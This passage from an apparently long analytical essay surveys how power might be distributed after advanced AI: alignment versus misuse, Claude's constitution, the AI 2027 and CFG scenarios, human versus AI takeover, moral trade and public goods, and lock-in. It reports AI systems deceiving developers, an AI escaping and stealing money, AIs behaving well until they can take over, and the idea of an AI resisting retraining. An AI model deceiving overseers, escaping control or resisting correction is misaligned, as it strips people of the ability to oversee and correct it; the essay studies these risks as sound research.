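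On these invented numbers, alignment would do more harm than good only if misuse were more than three times as bad as an AI takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not recommend giving up on alignment, but they put more weight on governance because it seldom reduces one risk by increasing the other. Independent risk assessments, clear liability for harm and less racing between developers should reduce both risks. Publishing the weights of powerful models is a harder case, because it gives more people the means to misuse the models, while keeping the weights secret leaves the power with a few people.

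### An AI that refuses its own makers

If an AI acts on its own goals, one of them could be to resist misuse. Anthropic is trying something like this with its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. It argues that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse to help. That check would disappear if AIs did their work, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as well. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it through a fair process, whether courts, elections or other institutions can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

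Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself," and compares it to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, calls this the most striking part of the constitution.

But Askell and colleagues also ask Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, which includes Anthropic's ability to retrain it. Claude may refuse an order, but it is not supposed to stop the company from training a more compliant successor. Its refusal is a much better defence against an outsider, or an employee acting alone, than against Anthropic as a whole. Making Claude resist retraining would prevent Anthropic from getting around its refusals this way, but would also make Claude more dangerous if its values turned out to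 be wrong.

Critics doubt that Anthropic's constitution constrains the company much. A constitution normally protects the ruled by limiting the ruler's power, as an essay in Lawfare points out, and Anthropic's is not designed to do this. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes it as an alignment tool that neither binds Anthropic nor creates legal liability. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is much too early to make the text hard to amend, but considers the question of how amendments should work unsettled. If Anthropic can rewrite a rule by itself, that rule protects the public only as long as the company wants to keep it. Publishing the constitution still helps, because outsiders can notice a change and object.

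### A committee with a superintelligence

*AI 2027* has two endings, and the happier one shows what control by a few people might look like. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, finds signs that its best AI is deceiving it. A joint committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers then build less capable AIs whose reasoning people can read, and use them to develop aligned ones. To protect the company's lead over China, the President in effect closes the five next-largest American projects and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

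Some of the people in charge begin to fantasise about taking over the world. Nobody tries, because some have scruples and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. Loyalties would also be hard to hide in AIs whose reasoning people can read. The committee now consists of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President. It adopts rules that require the full committee to approve any change to the AIs' instructions and let every member read the others' conversations with the AIs.

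These rules make it hard for one committee member to plot alone, but they leave the whole committee free to act together against the public. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the result a "takeover" in their summary. In the scenario, the superintelligence is loyal to the committee and gives its members excellent advice on pursuing their own goals. The members "thankfully" use their power in a way that is largely good for the world, and they release the AI to the public. China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker, and it agrees to cooperate in return for some resources in deep space. The good outcome depends on the character of 10 to 20 people whom nobody selected for that role.

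Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote the ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from that point in the story, not as a recommendation. They published their preferred plan in July 2026. They want instead to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified agreement between the United States and China, followed by a cautious decade in which people work on alignment and keep the process reversible.

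### Several people with obedient AI

Even if several people or groups control obedient AI, a takeover could still happen, because each may fear that another will act first. Seth Herd, who works on alignment, makes this argument in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because that is easier to achieve than good values and because people who run AGI projects like power. The first group with one could try to stop everyone else from building their own. Herd thinks it probably won't, because the attempt could fail or start a nuclear war, and because few people have the nerve. More and more people would then control AGIs that can improve themselves.

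If whoever attacks first wins, every holder has a reason to strike before the others do. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if they cooperated. Cooperation can develop when the same players meet repeatedly, but a successful first strike would prevent any further rounds.

The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of holders. If each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking in any year, independently of the others, the chance of 20 years without an attack is 55 per cent with three holders, 16 per cent with nine and 0.2 per cent with 30. This fits Herd's conclusion that the world might survive a handful of superintelligences under different governments, though not indefinitely.

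One commenter thought the argument contradicted itself by claiming both that the first attack wins and that the first group to have AGI would find it too difficult to stop everyone else. Herd replied that such an attack could be possible but bloody, so decent people would put it off until somebody worse carried it out. That makes the argument consistent, but only if an attack is hard enough to deter the first group and easy enough to tempt a later one.

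The assumption that attack has the advantage is also open to doubt. One commenter accepted it for biological weapons but not for most other fields. Another pointed out that an aggressor would face all the other holders at once, so more holders might mean stronger deterrence. If so, each holder would be less likely to attack as the number of holders grew, and the figures above would be too pessimistic. A third expected every holder's AI to warn that a race to strike first would be a disaster and to look for a cooperative alternative. This advice would help only if the holders trusted one another enough to act on it.

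None of this persuaded Herd that the problem had a workable solution. Herd hopes that the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI will see the danger, agree to stop others from building more, and share the benefits widely enough that other governments accept the arrangement. They would then use their obedient AI to work out how to build one with good values, and hand power to it before somebody ruthless gained control. Herd's plan for escaping a dangerous rivalry therefore also starts with a few people holding most of the power.

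### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though most people would probably assume the opposite.

Davidson starts by comparing how humans and AIs get their values. Evolution favoured people who were selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life often still rewards this. Developers reward AIs for being helpful and honest, and can monitor their behaviour far more closely than any society monitors its members. He finds current models nicer, more patient and more honest than people. He admits that future models may get most of their training from automated tasks that reward success, which could leave them with drives such as using resources efficiently. Such an AI might waste much of the future, but he expects it would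 still create a lot that humans value.

Humans or AIs who seize power are not typical. Invented scores for how good someone's values are can illustrate Davidson's point. Suppose that AIs average 60 and humans 40, that the scores follow a bell curve, and that anyone who scores below 30 would seize power if they could.

| Group | Average of everyone | Spread (standard deviation) | Average of those who would seize power |
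|---|---|---|---|
| AIs | 60 | 30 | 14 |
| Humans, if their values vary little | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Humans, if their values vary as much as AIs' | 40 | 30 | 9 |

If human values vary less than AI values might, the human who takes over is better than the AI, even though AIs are better on average. Davidson sees some reason to think human values do vary less, because nearly everyone likes happiness, friendship and games, while nobody knows what future AIs will care about. But he notes that people differ enormously in how kind they are, and that those who seize power are likely to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous. If human values vary enough, the AI that takes over is better than the human.

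Davidson does not think a single threshold describes the situation well, because whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for rules than on how good their long-term goals are. An AI takeover shows that developers failed to make the AI accept human control, but it is weaker evidence that they failed to give it decent goals. If a takeover were no evidence about goals, the AI in the example would keep its average of 60 and easily beat the human.

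He also argues that humans are more prone than AIs to sadism and revenge, and more likely to make disastrous mistakes, though a ruler who took AI advice could avoid the mistakes. On the other hand, he says, people who seize power often mistreat others to get ahead. A ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth has less reason to do so, and might behave better than their rise to power would suggest, unless they enjoy cruelty for its own sake.

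Readers on the forum LessWrong disputed much of this in the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Several thought that which takeover would be worse depends on how difficult alignment is. If it is easy, an AI that takes over may still have mostly good values. If it is hard, the AI's goals could be almost anything, and good behaviour in training would be little evidence of them, because a capable AI would behave well until it no longer had to, whatever it wanted. Davidson doubts that its goals would be alien, since he thinks people and AIs tend to form the same broad concepts. A commenter replied that AIs have often learned goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended.

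Commenters also disagreed about the risk of extinction. One argued that an AI takeover is much more likely to kill everyone than a human one, because almost no competent person wants humanity to die out and most of what people want involves other people. Another replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler protected his inner circle, this commenter argued, but he also needed its help, and if he'd had AIs to replace anyone he disliked, he might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity. The first commenter still saw a great difference between that and extinction, because the survivors would have some chance of a better future. That chance may be small if loyal AIs keep the ruler in power.

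A human tyrant might care only about what is nearby. One commenter expected most power-seekers to have no strong wishes about other galaxies, so life would be worst near the ruler and fairly good across most of the universe. Others pointed out that many people hold ugly views about how everyone should live, and that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible might claim all the matter within reach.

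Human control compares least favourably with an AI takeover when the person in control stole the AI. Someone who can steal a powerful model from a large company or the American government is likely to be more dangerous than the average person running an AI project. One commenter therefore saw Davidson's argument as a strong reason to protect model weights, which would also make an AI takeover less likely.

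## What happens if control is shared among many people and states?

If nobody seizes control, people with very different ideas of a good future will each hold some of the power and resources. The result depends less on any one person's character than on the deals people can make and keep. They might fight, vote, or divide everything up and live separately. They might also trade, which is the main reason to hope that shared control could still lead to a future close to the best one.

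### Moral trade

In their essay for Forethought on convergence and compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a small group with unusual moral aims could get most of what it wants through trade. Similarly, a multimillionaire who badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can acquire most of them while owning a tiny part of the world's wealth, because most collectors would rather have the money. In a moral trade, at least one side is trying to make the world better by its own standards. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer dropping litter, and both will think the world has improved.

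The possible gains are much larger in space. Suppose most people would be content with a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other 20 billion or so reachable galaxies to the minority. The minority would give up about one part in 20 billion of what it wanted, and the majority would give up almost nothing it cared about. Only a few people would then need to aim at a narrow target to reach it, as long as everyone else wanted something different.

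Groups can also share the same resources. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might build one society whose members are both blissful and wise. If most people care little about digital minds but could treat them well with little sacrifice, the few who do care could offer them something in return for doing so. Aligned AI should make such deals easier, because it could search for them with little effort and help each side trust that the other will keep its word.

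### Where trade breaks down

The Milky Way deal works because the majority soon has enough. But once very rich people have satisfied the wants that are easy to fill, they may be left with wants that have no limit, and value each further galaxy as much as the last. Economists call such preferences linear. Two groups with linear preferences and incompatible uses for a galaxy have little to offer each other, since whatever one gains the other loses. Agreeing on what matters can make bargaining harder. Two groups may both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods, and either would find it easier to bargain with an environmentalist than with the other.

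If the correct moral view is also linear, the outcome depends heavily on how much its supporters own before any trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in N has the right altruistic aims, such people make up about ten in N of those with linear preferences of any kind. If one person in 10,000 has those aims, this group would have about a thousandth of the resources held by people with linear preferences, far too little for a mostly-great future.

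Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), reply that this treats the total as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in engines and another in computing, and both would gain from the time saved, because each year of delay puts more of the universe out of reach. New inventions could also let everyone do more with the same matter. These gains are real, but they don't change the shares. If trade doubled what every galaxy could produce, the value of the best feasible future would double too, and a group with a thousandth of the galaxies would still achieve about a thousandth of that value.

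The date of the bargain also matters. People who bargained now might be satisfied with goods they would soon have enough of. If they waited until they were rich, they would want more galaxies, and those who owned galaxies would have to agree to give them up. People today also don't know what they will want after long reflection, so they may be more willing to accept a fair procedure now than once they know which side they are on.

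Voting can also prevent trades. Most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most people do not value but a minority values highly. A majority could likewise ban what a minority considered the best use of distant space, even if the majority lost nothing by allowing it.

Threats are a worse problem, because they can leave people worse off than if they had never met. Suppose Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't mind it. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Giving in leaves Bob with less to use for anything good, but if he refuses, Alice may carry out the threat so that people believe her next one. People with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and they could lose most of what they have even if nobody carries out a threat.

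Even a few threats, once carried out, could do great damage if suffering counts for more than happiness. MacAskill gives bads a weight of 4 to 10 relative to goods. If a given resource can produce happiness or suffering of equal intensity, and everything not used for threats goes to its best use, the future would fall below half of the best feasible value once threats took up more than 10 per cent of resources at a weight of 4, or about 4.5 per cent at a weight of 10. On views that count goods and bads separately and cap each, a much smaller amount would be enough.

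Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if people could prevent such threats, trade would probably produce a mostly-great future on every kind of view they consider except linear ones. They admit that they have not studied threats closely. Little has been written publicly about threats, partly because researchers fear that publicity would encourage people to make them. It is also not obvious to Moorhouse and MacAskill that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

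### Moral public goods

Trade between people who want different things fails when their preferences are linear, but people may also want some of the same things. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. If it exists, everyone who wants it benefits, whoever paid for it. In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagined nobles who are vastly richer than peasants but care very little about them. A noble who gives alone makes little difference, but all the nobles may prefer a heavy tax on themselves, because each pays only one share and benefits from everyone's.

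Suppose each of 100 parties has one unit to spend, and values a unit spent on some shared moral good at 0.02 of a unit spent on itself. A party that gives alone gives up 1 and gets back 0.02, so none gives. If all 100 sign a binding agreement to give their unit, each gets 100 × 0.02 = 2 in return for 1. The agreement has to be binding because a party that kept its unit while the other 99 gave would have 1 + 1.98 = 2.98. With fewer than 50 parties, each would get back less than it gave, so the agreement would not be worth signing.

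If a single ruler with the same preferences held all 100 units, the ruler would get 100 from spending them on personal projects and only 2 from spending them on the shared good, so the ruler would spend nothing on the shared good. This happens because the ruler has nobody to make the agreement with, not because anyone has become more selfish.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, develops this argument using a model with 10 billion people and $100 trillion. These people want basic goods, which matter less to them the more they have, and personal projects such as simulations of themselves, which they want without limit. They also care very slightly about a good that everyone values, such as new civilisations full of happy people.

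| Who holds the $100 trillion | Basic goods | Personal projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost everything | $0 |
| 10 billion people without an agreement | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with a binding agreement | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Each person in the model values a dollar of personal projects 5 billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good, so the agreement needs at least 5 billion people. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think that ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, which would require far fewer people. If they are right, then as long as people care at least a little about the shared good, their degree of selfishness matters less and what they care about in common matters more.

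Even if power is divided, somebody has to make people pay for shared goods. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs is fragile. If each of 100 parties independently has a 99 per cent chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is only 37 per cent. If 90 signatures are enough, each party can hold out in the hope that 90 others will sign. With advanced technology, people might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the good, so that nobody would expect them to contribute. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor therefore think the best arrangement is widely shared power under governments that can tax people for goods they vote for. They are wary of a future with millions of independent territories that nobody can tax.

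The argument depends on people's preferences. Today many people seem to give a fairly fixed share of their income to good causes, and rarely give more when they learn that a charity achieves a lot per dollar. If that doesn't change, an agreement that makes the shared good cheaper won't lead them to spend more on it. A commenter on *Moral public goods* suspected that donors mainly want to be seen as good people, even if only by themselves, because otherwise they would try harder to organise joint giving.

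A ruler whose selfish wants are easy to satisfy might even do better than many parties sharing control. In a variant of the illustration, nobody has use for more than one unit of personal spending, and each values the shared good at only 0.005. The ruler spends one unit on personal projects and 99 on the shared good. The 100 parties would get only 0.5 for each unit they gave, so they spend everything on themselves.

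People may also prefer to cooperate with those most like them. Suppose the 100 parties belong to ten nations of ten, and each values its own nation's glory at 0.3. An agreement within a nation returns 3 for every 1 contributed, which is more than the 2 they could get by cooperating with everyone. A shared aim can also be bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor expect the good cases to outweigh such cases, because most people's values do not directly conflict.

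They also describe how even a single ruler might come to fund shared goods. If the universe is large enough, it may contain a vast number of beings who reason much as the ruler does. Choosing the shared good would give the ruler evidence that they choose it too, and the ruler would value what they created. This idea, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, needs no enforcement, because a ruler who decides to free-ride gets evidence that the others will do the same. It works only for rulers who treat evidence about distant strangers as a reason to act, so it offers little protection against a bad ruler.

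### How many people should share power?

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that power should be spread among 10,000 to a million powerholders, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. The main model has three kinds of people. "Bodhisattvas" want to use as much of the universe as possible for the right ends, rivals want just as much of it for incompatible ends, and "easygoers" are content with places near home. Bodhisattvas and rivals therefore split distant space, and in this model the value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share.

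If p is the proportion of bodhisattvas, q the proportion of rivals and N the number of powerholders, the expected value is:

(1 − (1 − p − q)^N) × p/(p + q)

The first factor is the chance that at least one powerholder is a bodhisattva or a rival. The table uses the essay's example of one bodhisattva and one rival in every 10,000 people. The last column adds "destroyers", any one of whom reduces the value to zero. It assumes one destroyer in every 100,000 people, a rate chosen for this illustration.

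| Powerholders | Expected value, no destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | Almost 0% |

Destroyers change the answer completely only if one person acting alone can ruin everything. According to the essay, this is rather unlikely, because other powerholders could foresee the danger and insist on safeguards before letting anyone leave the solar system. The ratio of rivals to bodhisattvas matters just as much. With a thousand rivals for each bodhisattva, the value would never rise above 0.1 per cent, however many people shared power.

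Nobody knows these rates. The essay's range for bodhisattvas runs from one in four people to one in a million, and it warns that the results are very sensitive to such guesses. Its models also leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of person who tends to seize it, so the essay's best guess is that the ideal number of powerholders is higher than the models suggest. The useful result is that going from one powerholder to thousands makes an enormous difference, while going from millions to billions makes little. A coup by a small group is therefore worse than a world where wealth is merely very unequal. The result assumes that powerholders vary widely, but ten thousand employees of one AI company would vary far less than ten thousand people drawn at random.

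Diversity might also improve people's values. A dictator surrounded by flatterers hears few good objections, but ten or a hundred powerholders who disagree can argue as equals, if they talk to one another instead of retreating to agreeable AIs. Someone with a rare moral view could develop the best case for it and persuade the rest. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes a draft in which the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen make a similar point about societies today. Most unusual moral visions will be mistaken, but a few may be real advances, so it helps if some people explore them.

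### Markets and elections in the far future

Goldstein and Salib think that writers on the long-term future worry too much about the best outcome and too little about institutions. They defend "long-term liberalism", the view that people should keep relying on markets and democratic government even after they settle other galaxies. They cite Karl Marx as a warning, because he saw real dangers in industrial capitalism and concluded that it was heading for a crisis. They point out that wages rose and governments built welfare states, through reforms that nobody could have predicted in detail.

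In markets, people reveal what they know and want through what they buy, including things they could not put into words. An AI planner might process that information better, but it would still have to obtain it. Democracy gives leaders a reason to serve the public. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. If 100 supporters are enough, each can have $10 million. If the leader needs 50 million voters, a cash gift would be only $20 each, and roads or research will usually win more votes. Elections also let people remove a bad government without agreeing on the best policy.

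In response to the narrow-target argument, Goldstein and Salib say we should choose whichever institutions produce the most value on average. They compare two strategies. In one, a small group with good morals seizes power, with a 20 per cent chance of achieving half the possible value, for an expected value of 10 per cent. In the other, liberal institutions are certain to achieve 45 per cent of the possible value. They add that liberalism would be the right choice even at 10 per cent, if nothing else could do as well.

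This could all be true even if the target is narrow. The comparison also depends on the 45 per cent, which they made up. MacAskill puts flourishing at 5 to 10 per cent, and if liberal institutions delivered only that much, seizing power would come out ahead by the same arithmetic. The better reply is to reject the other numbers, because a 20 per cent chance that the kind of people who tend to seize power would steer the world to half of its possible value looks far too generous.

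Another difficulty is that markets serve those who can pay, which excludes animals and people who will never exist. The theorems that Goldstein and Salib rely on show that, under ideal conditions, trade continues until nobody can gain without somebody else losing. "Gain" means getting more of what one prefers, which they grant may differ from what is good for someone. MacAskill accepts that the pursuit of self-interest has made humanity vastly richer, but notes that selfish people have no reason to create additional happy lives and might create miserable digital servants if it suited them.

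Goldstein and Salib address the worry that people will avoid unwelcome moral arguments. They argue that people who isolate themselves to protect a belief win no converts to it. As they acknowledge, this helps only if open debate favours true ideas over catchy ones.

They do think liberal institutions would need large changes. To stop AIs from outvoting humans by copying themselves, the law might deny votes to AIs that merely follow a person's wishes, cap the share of votes that AIs hold in total, or limit how fast they reproduce. Constitutions would have to keep ordinary majorities from overturning these rules.

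### Directing AI that nobody can follow

To be in charge, voters and owners must be able to direct AIs whose work they cannot follow. *What Success Might Look Like* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who runs a company with a superintelligence called SuperMind. Each morning, a copy of SuperMind named Bob shows her models of the company's work, and she questions him for several hours before they settle on a few decisions for her to make. Bob prepares overnight, and before each meeting, AIs built by another company check his plans and a human liaison officer tries out his demonstrations.

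Alice will never understand the research, so she needs to know how it affects things she does understand. A shopper can similarly tell that a product is faulty without knowing how to make it. This works less well when humans lack concepts for the important consequences, as with Conitzer's ants. The liaison officer could not catch Bob in a lie either, so the arrangement depends on Bob's honesty and on the other AIs.

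Above the companies, an international institution led by humans sets the rules and values for nearly all powerful AIs. Users can adjust their own AIs but cannot override the rules. Countries still exist, but only a few have real power, so control is not very widely shared. The arrangement also depends on people paying attention. If only Alice stopped, the AIs would manage well for a long time, but if everyone did, the system would eventually fail.

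### Paths between states

*What Success Might Look Like* doesn't explain how countries would come to trust such an institution. *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the European think tank CFG, describes several routes, each with two endings. In the "Diplomacy" scenario, an AI escapes and steals about $140,000 before its developer shuts it down. The scare leads the United States and China to stop their companies from releasing more capable models.

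In the ending called "Licensed utopia", researchers learn to detect deception in AIs and to align them reliably. In 2031 the United States, the European Union, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty. Licensed companies may build models up to a capability limit, which the treaty nations review each year and can raise by a supermajority. The International Atomic Energy Agency enforces the rules. A country outside the treaty still tries to steal a model. It fails, but two researchers give away secrets under blackmail.

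The other ending, "Unstable pause", starts from the same agreement, but alignment lags and neither side can check what the other is doing. In 2031 the United States begins a "controlled pilot" of AI researchers, China copies it within days, and generals on both sides treat the pilots as a sprint. In CFG's scenarios, successful alignment thus makes a lasting treaty much easier, but this link is an untested assumption. In the "Arms race" scenario, the great powers either go to war over Taiwan or settle into a fragile balance between blocs that mistrust one another.

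Shared control may not last. *Freeing Thucydides* calls it plausible that rivalry will end with one actor holding all military power worldwide. A commenter objected that as the stakes rise, rivals may find the risk of losing intolerable and go to war before reaching a deal.

### Who gets the income?

Once human labour is worth little, people's income depends on what they own and what others give them. Each of these scenarios is based on different assumptions about both.

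| Picture | Who owns the AI or the resources | How other people get an income |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trade | Many groups, some with unusual moral aims | From the resources they start with |
| The $100 trillion model | Everyone, in equal shares | From their own share |
| *Liberalism Forever* | Private owners, perhaps including AIs that own themselves | Taxes and transfers, and possibly wages |
| *What Success Might Look Like* | Left open, though companies run the AIs | Left open; AIs create all the wealth, and people seek status in new ways |
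| "Licensed utopia" | A few licensed companies | A 25 per cent AI tax that treaty nations share, and redistribution at home |
| "Silicon blackmail", an ending of CFG's "Big AI" scenario | Five American companies | Mostly from work, since AI still needs human oversight; shareholders and executives gain most |

The treaty nations in "Licensed utopia" divide the AI tax according to population and development needs. If AI produced 80 per cent of the world's income and the tax applied to all of it, the nations would share 20 per cent of world income and the companies would keep 60 per cent before any national taxes. Most people's living standards would depend on how much more their own governments could collect, and a poor country with no AI companies would have little to tax.

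Goldstein and Salib expect voters to demand redistribution, because nearly all of them would need it. They reject Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with oil states. Those governments own the oil and need few citizens to sell it, whereas a government that taxed privately owned AIs would still need the owners to pay their taxes and keep producing. If one company owned all the AI, the majority could vote to break it up or take it over. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that wages must disappear. AIs might be so fully occupied with more valuable work that people could still earn a good living from the remaining work, unless AIs and humans competed for the same scarce land and energy.

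The reply about oil states is partly right, but owners can withhold taxes only if the state cannot seize their AIs, and a majority can take over a company only if the police and army, by then largely automated, obey the vote. Welfare states developed while governments still needed workers and soldiers. Redistribution would therefore be safest if people secured it before governments stopped needing them, for example through a protected share in AI companies for every citizen.

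## Could early decisions become permanent?

Some early decisions about a world with superintelligence might last as long as civilisation does. Aligned AI could give a government officials and soldiers that never die and that keep the same aims for as long as the government wants, which no government has ever had. Later generations have put right many past mistakes as governments fell, treaties lapsed and grandchildren disagreed with their grandparents. They might also correct a bad division of income or territory made by the people in charge after alignment, unless AI officials and soldiers kept enforcing it.

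### Lock-in and ordinary path-dependence

In ordinary path-dependence, an early choice makes the alternatives harder to take up later. People may keep a technology or a rule because they have invested in it, because everyone around them uses it, or because of an early accident. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) gives the example of AI companies, some of which publish their models' weights while others only sell access. This difference is already shaping how people use and govern AI. Such choices can last for decades, but people can usually reverse them if they are willing to pay for the change.

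Lock-in is the extreme case, in which an outcome or a set of values becomes very hard to change for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a given moment if an extremely well-informed observer would have been notably uncertain about its long-run form before then, but would give far fewer outcomes any real chance afterwards. On this definition, a dictator who could step down at any time but never will has locked in the dictatorship.

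There is no sharp line between lock-in and path-dependence, because "notably uncertain" has no exact threshold. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill therefore looks for effects that could easily have turned out differently, last for a sizeable part of civilisation's lifetime, and change how good we should expect the future to be. Whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world might be one such effect, even if the winner's system of government later changes a great deal.

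MacAskill guesses that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures the spread of possible outcomes in squared units, so the standard deviation would fall by about 18 per cent. He expects most of the reduction to come from events other than extinction or AI takeover. If he is right, most of what will be settled this century is still open even if alignment succeeds.

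### A constitution that enforces itself

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a wide variety of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They mostly leave aside whether anyone would want to. Their argument needs the following assumptions:

1. AGI exists and can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.
2. People can align an AGI with a goal they choose.
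3. They can keep their AIs aligned while those AIs learn about a changing world.
4. One institution has uncontested military and economic dominance, whether it won this by force or most of the world's powers agreed to set it up.
5. The institution's goal includes keeping that dominance.
6. Nothing beyond its control, such as a stronger alien civilisation, destroys it.

MacAskill condenses the plan into four steps. First, the dominant power aligns an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. Second, it gives the AGI the means of enforcement. For instance, every military and police robot might obey the constitution, refer unclear cases to the AGI, and stop anyone from building armed AIs with other loyalties. Third, the power stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places. Fourth, as the AGIs in service learn and change, the power reloads the original to check that they still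 follow the constitution.

Copying works because digital errors are easy to correct. Suppose that each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of corruption before the next check, and that the computer uses the version held by the majority. The chance that the majority is wrong is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies, 1 in 100,000 with five, and 1 in 2 billion with eleven. These odds hold only if the errors are independent, so the copies must be far enough apart that no single earthquake or bomb can destroy them together.

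The stored original AGI is more useful than a written text because people could run it again, describe a new case and get a ruling. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined.

Error correction preserves an AI's data, but learning could still change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting AIs to a tested state, and having less experienced copies supervise those that have learned more. For an important decision, the institution could run many copies of the original AI, give them the evidence in different orders, and see whether they agree. If some argument kept changing the AIs' values, the institution could keep it from them, or even stop all philosophical and technological development. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the drift it wanted to. They warn that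 resetting and testing minds might be a moral catastrophe if the AIs are moral patients.

The institution must also survive disasters and enemies. Toby Ord puts the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 this century. At that rate, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years, and AIs with their own power supply would cope better than humans if the sky darkened. The institution could watch for rebels by assigning an AI to every person. In 2022, renting computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching 8 billion people all year would have cost about $700 trillion, several times the world's output. If the price fell a thousandfold, it would cost $700 billion. The institution might need far less surveillance, since it could concentrate on weapons of mass destruction and unauthorised space travel.

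Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but are less sure about alignment and drift. Assuming that alignment succeeds therefore settles one of the two points they doubt most. The alignment they need is also comparatively easy, because the AI only has to be about as capable as a human, and a dominant institution without competitors could use slow and expensive methods. The same alignment that prevents an AI takeover would also let people preserve a cruel or mistaken constitution.

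### Other ways for decisions to last

MacAskill adds several mechanisms, most of which do not require a single ruler.

| Mechanism | Why decisions would last | Does it need a single ruler? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enforced constitution | AIs keep applying the same rules | Yes, for one constitution worldwide; separate countries could each have their own |
| Immortality | The same people stay in power | No, though one immortal ruler is the clearest case |
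| Design of new minds | New generations hold the values their makers choose | No |
| Self-modification | People make their own beliefs unshakeable | No, but they must keep their influence |
| End of technological surprise | No new invention upsets the balance of power | No |
| Absence of rivals | No outsider can force a change | It needs a single dominant power, which could be a democratic world government |
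| Defence outrunning attack in space | Owners can keep whatever they first claimed | No, it preserves a division of power |

MacAskill imagines Stalin becoming immortal by uploading his mind, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without the copies, immortality might change less than one would expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most lose power for reasons other than ageing. But they also cite Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

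Designing new minds could preserve mistakes even in a free society. If moral progress happens partly because the young do not fully share their parents' values, it might stop once parents and companies could choose the next generation's values. People who could modify their own minds could also fix their own beliefs. A believer might choose to become certain of a religion whatever the evidence, and others might feel pressure to do the same to prove their loyalty.

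New technology has often upset the existing order, but eventually there may be nothing important left to invent. Advanced AI could also help rulers foresee dangers and avoid the mistakes that have brought down past governments.

If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, which MacAskill thinks is more likely than not, their first allocation could shape ownership indefinitely. This could be true whether people claimed systems by arriving first, bought them at auction or received them under an agreed formula. An invasion would take years and be visible long in advance, and a cloud of dust could wreck ships travelling near the speed of light. The allocation might happen early, because sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. MacAskill does not count strong defences alone as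 lock-in, since ideas could still spread between systems that nobody can conquer.

Rulers would not need all of this technology at the start. A government that can secure itself for 10 years can use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". If it has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, but it will eventually fall. If that chance instead starts at 10 per cent and halves with each period, the government has an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. Because each period is twice as long as the last, permanent rule requires the yearly risk to more than halve from one period to the next.

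### Lock-in that nobody chooses

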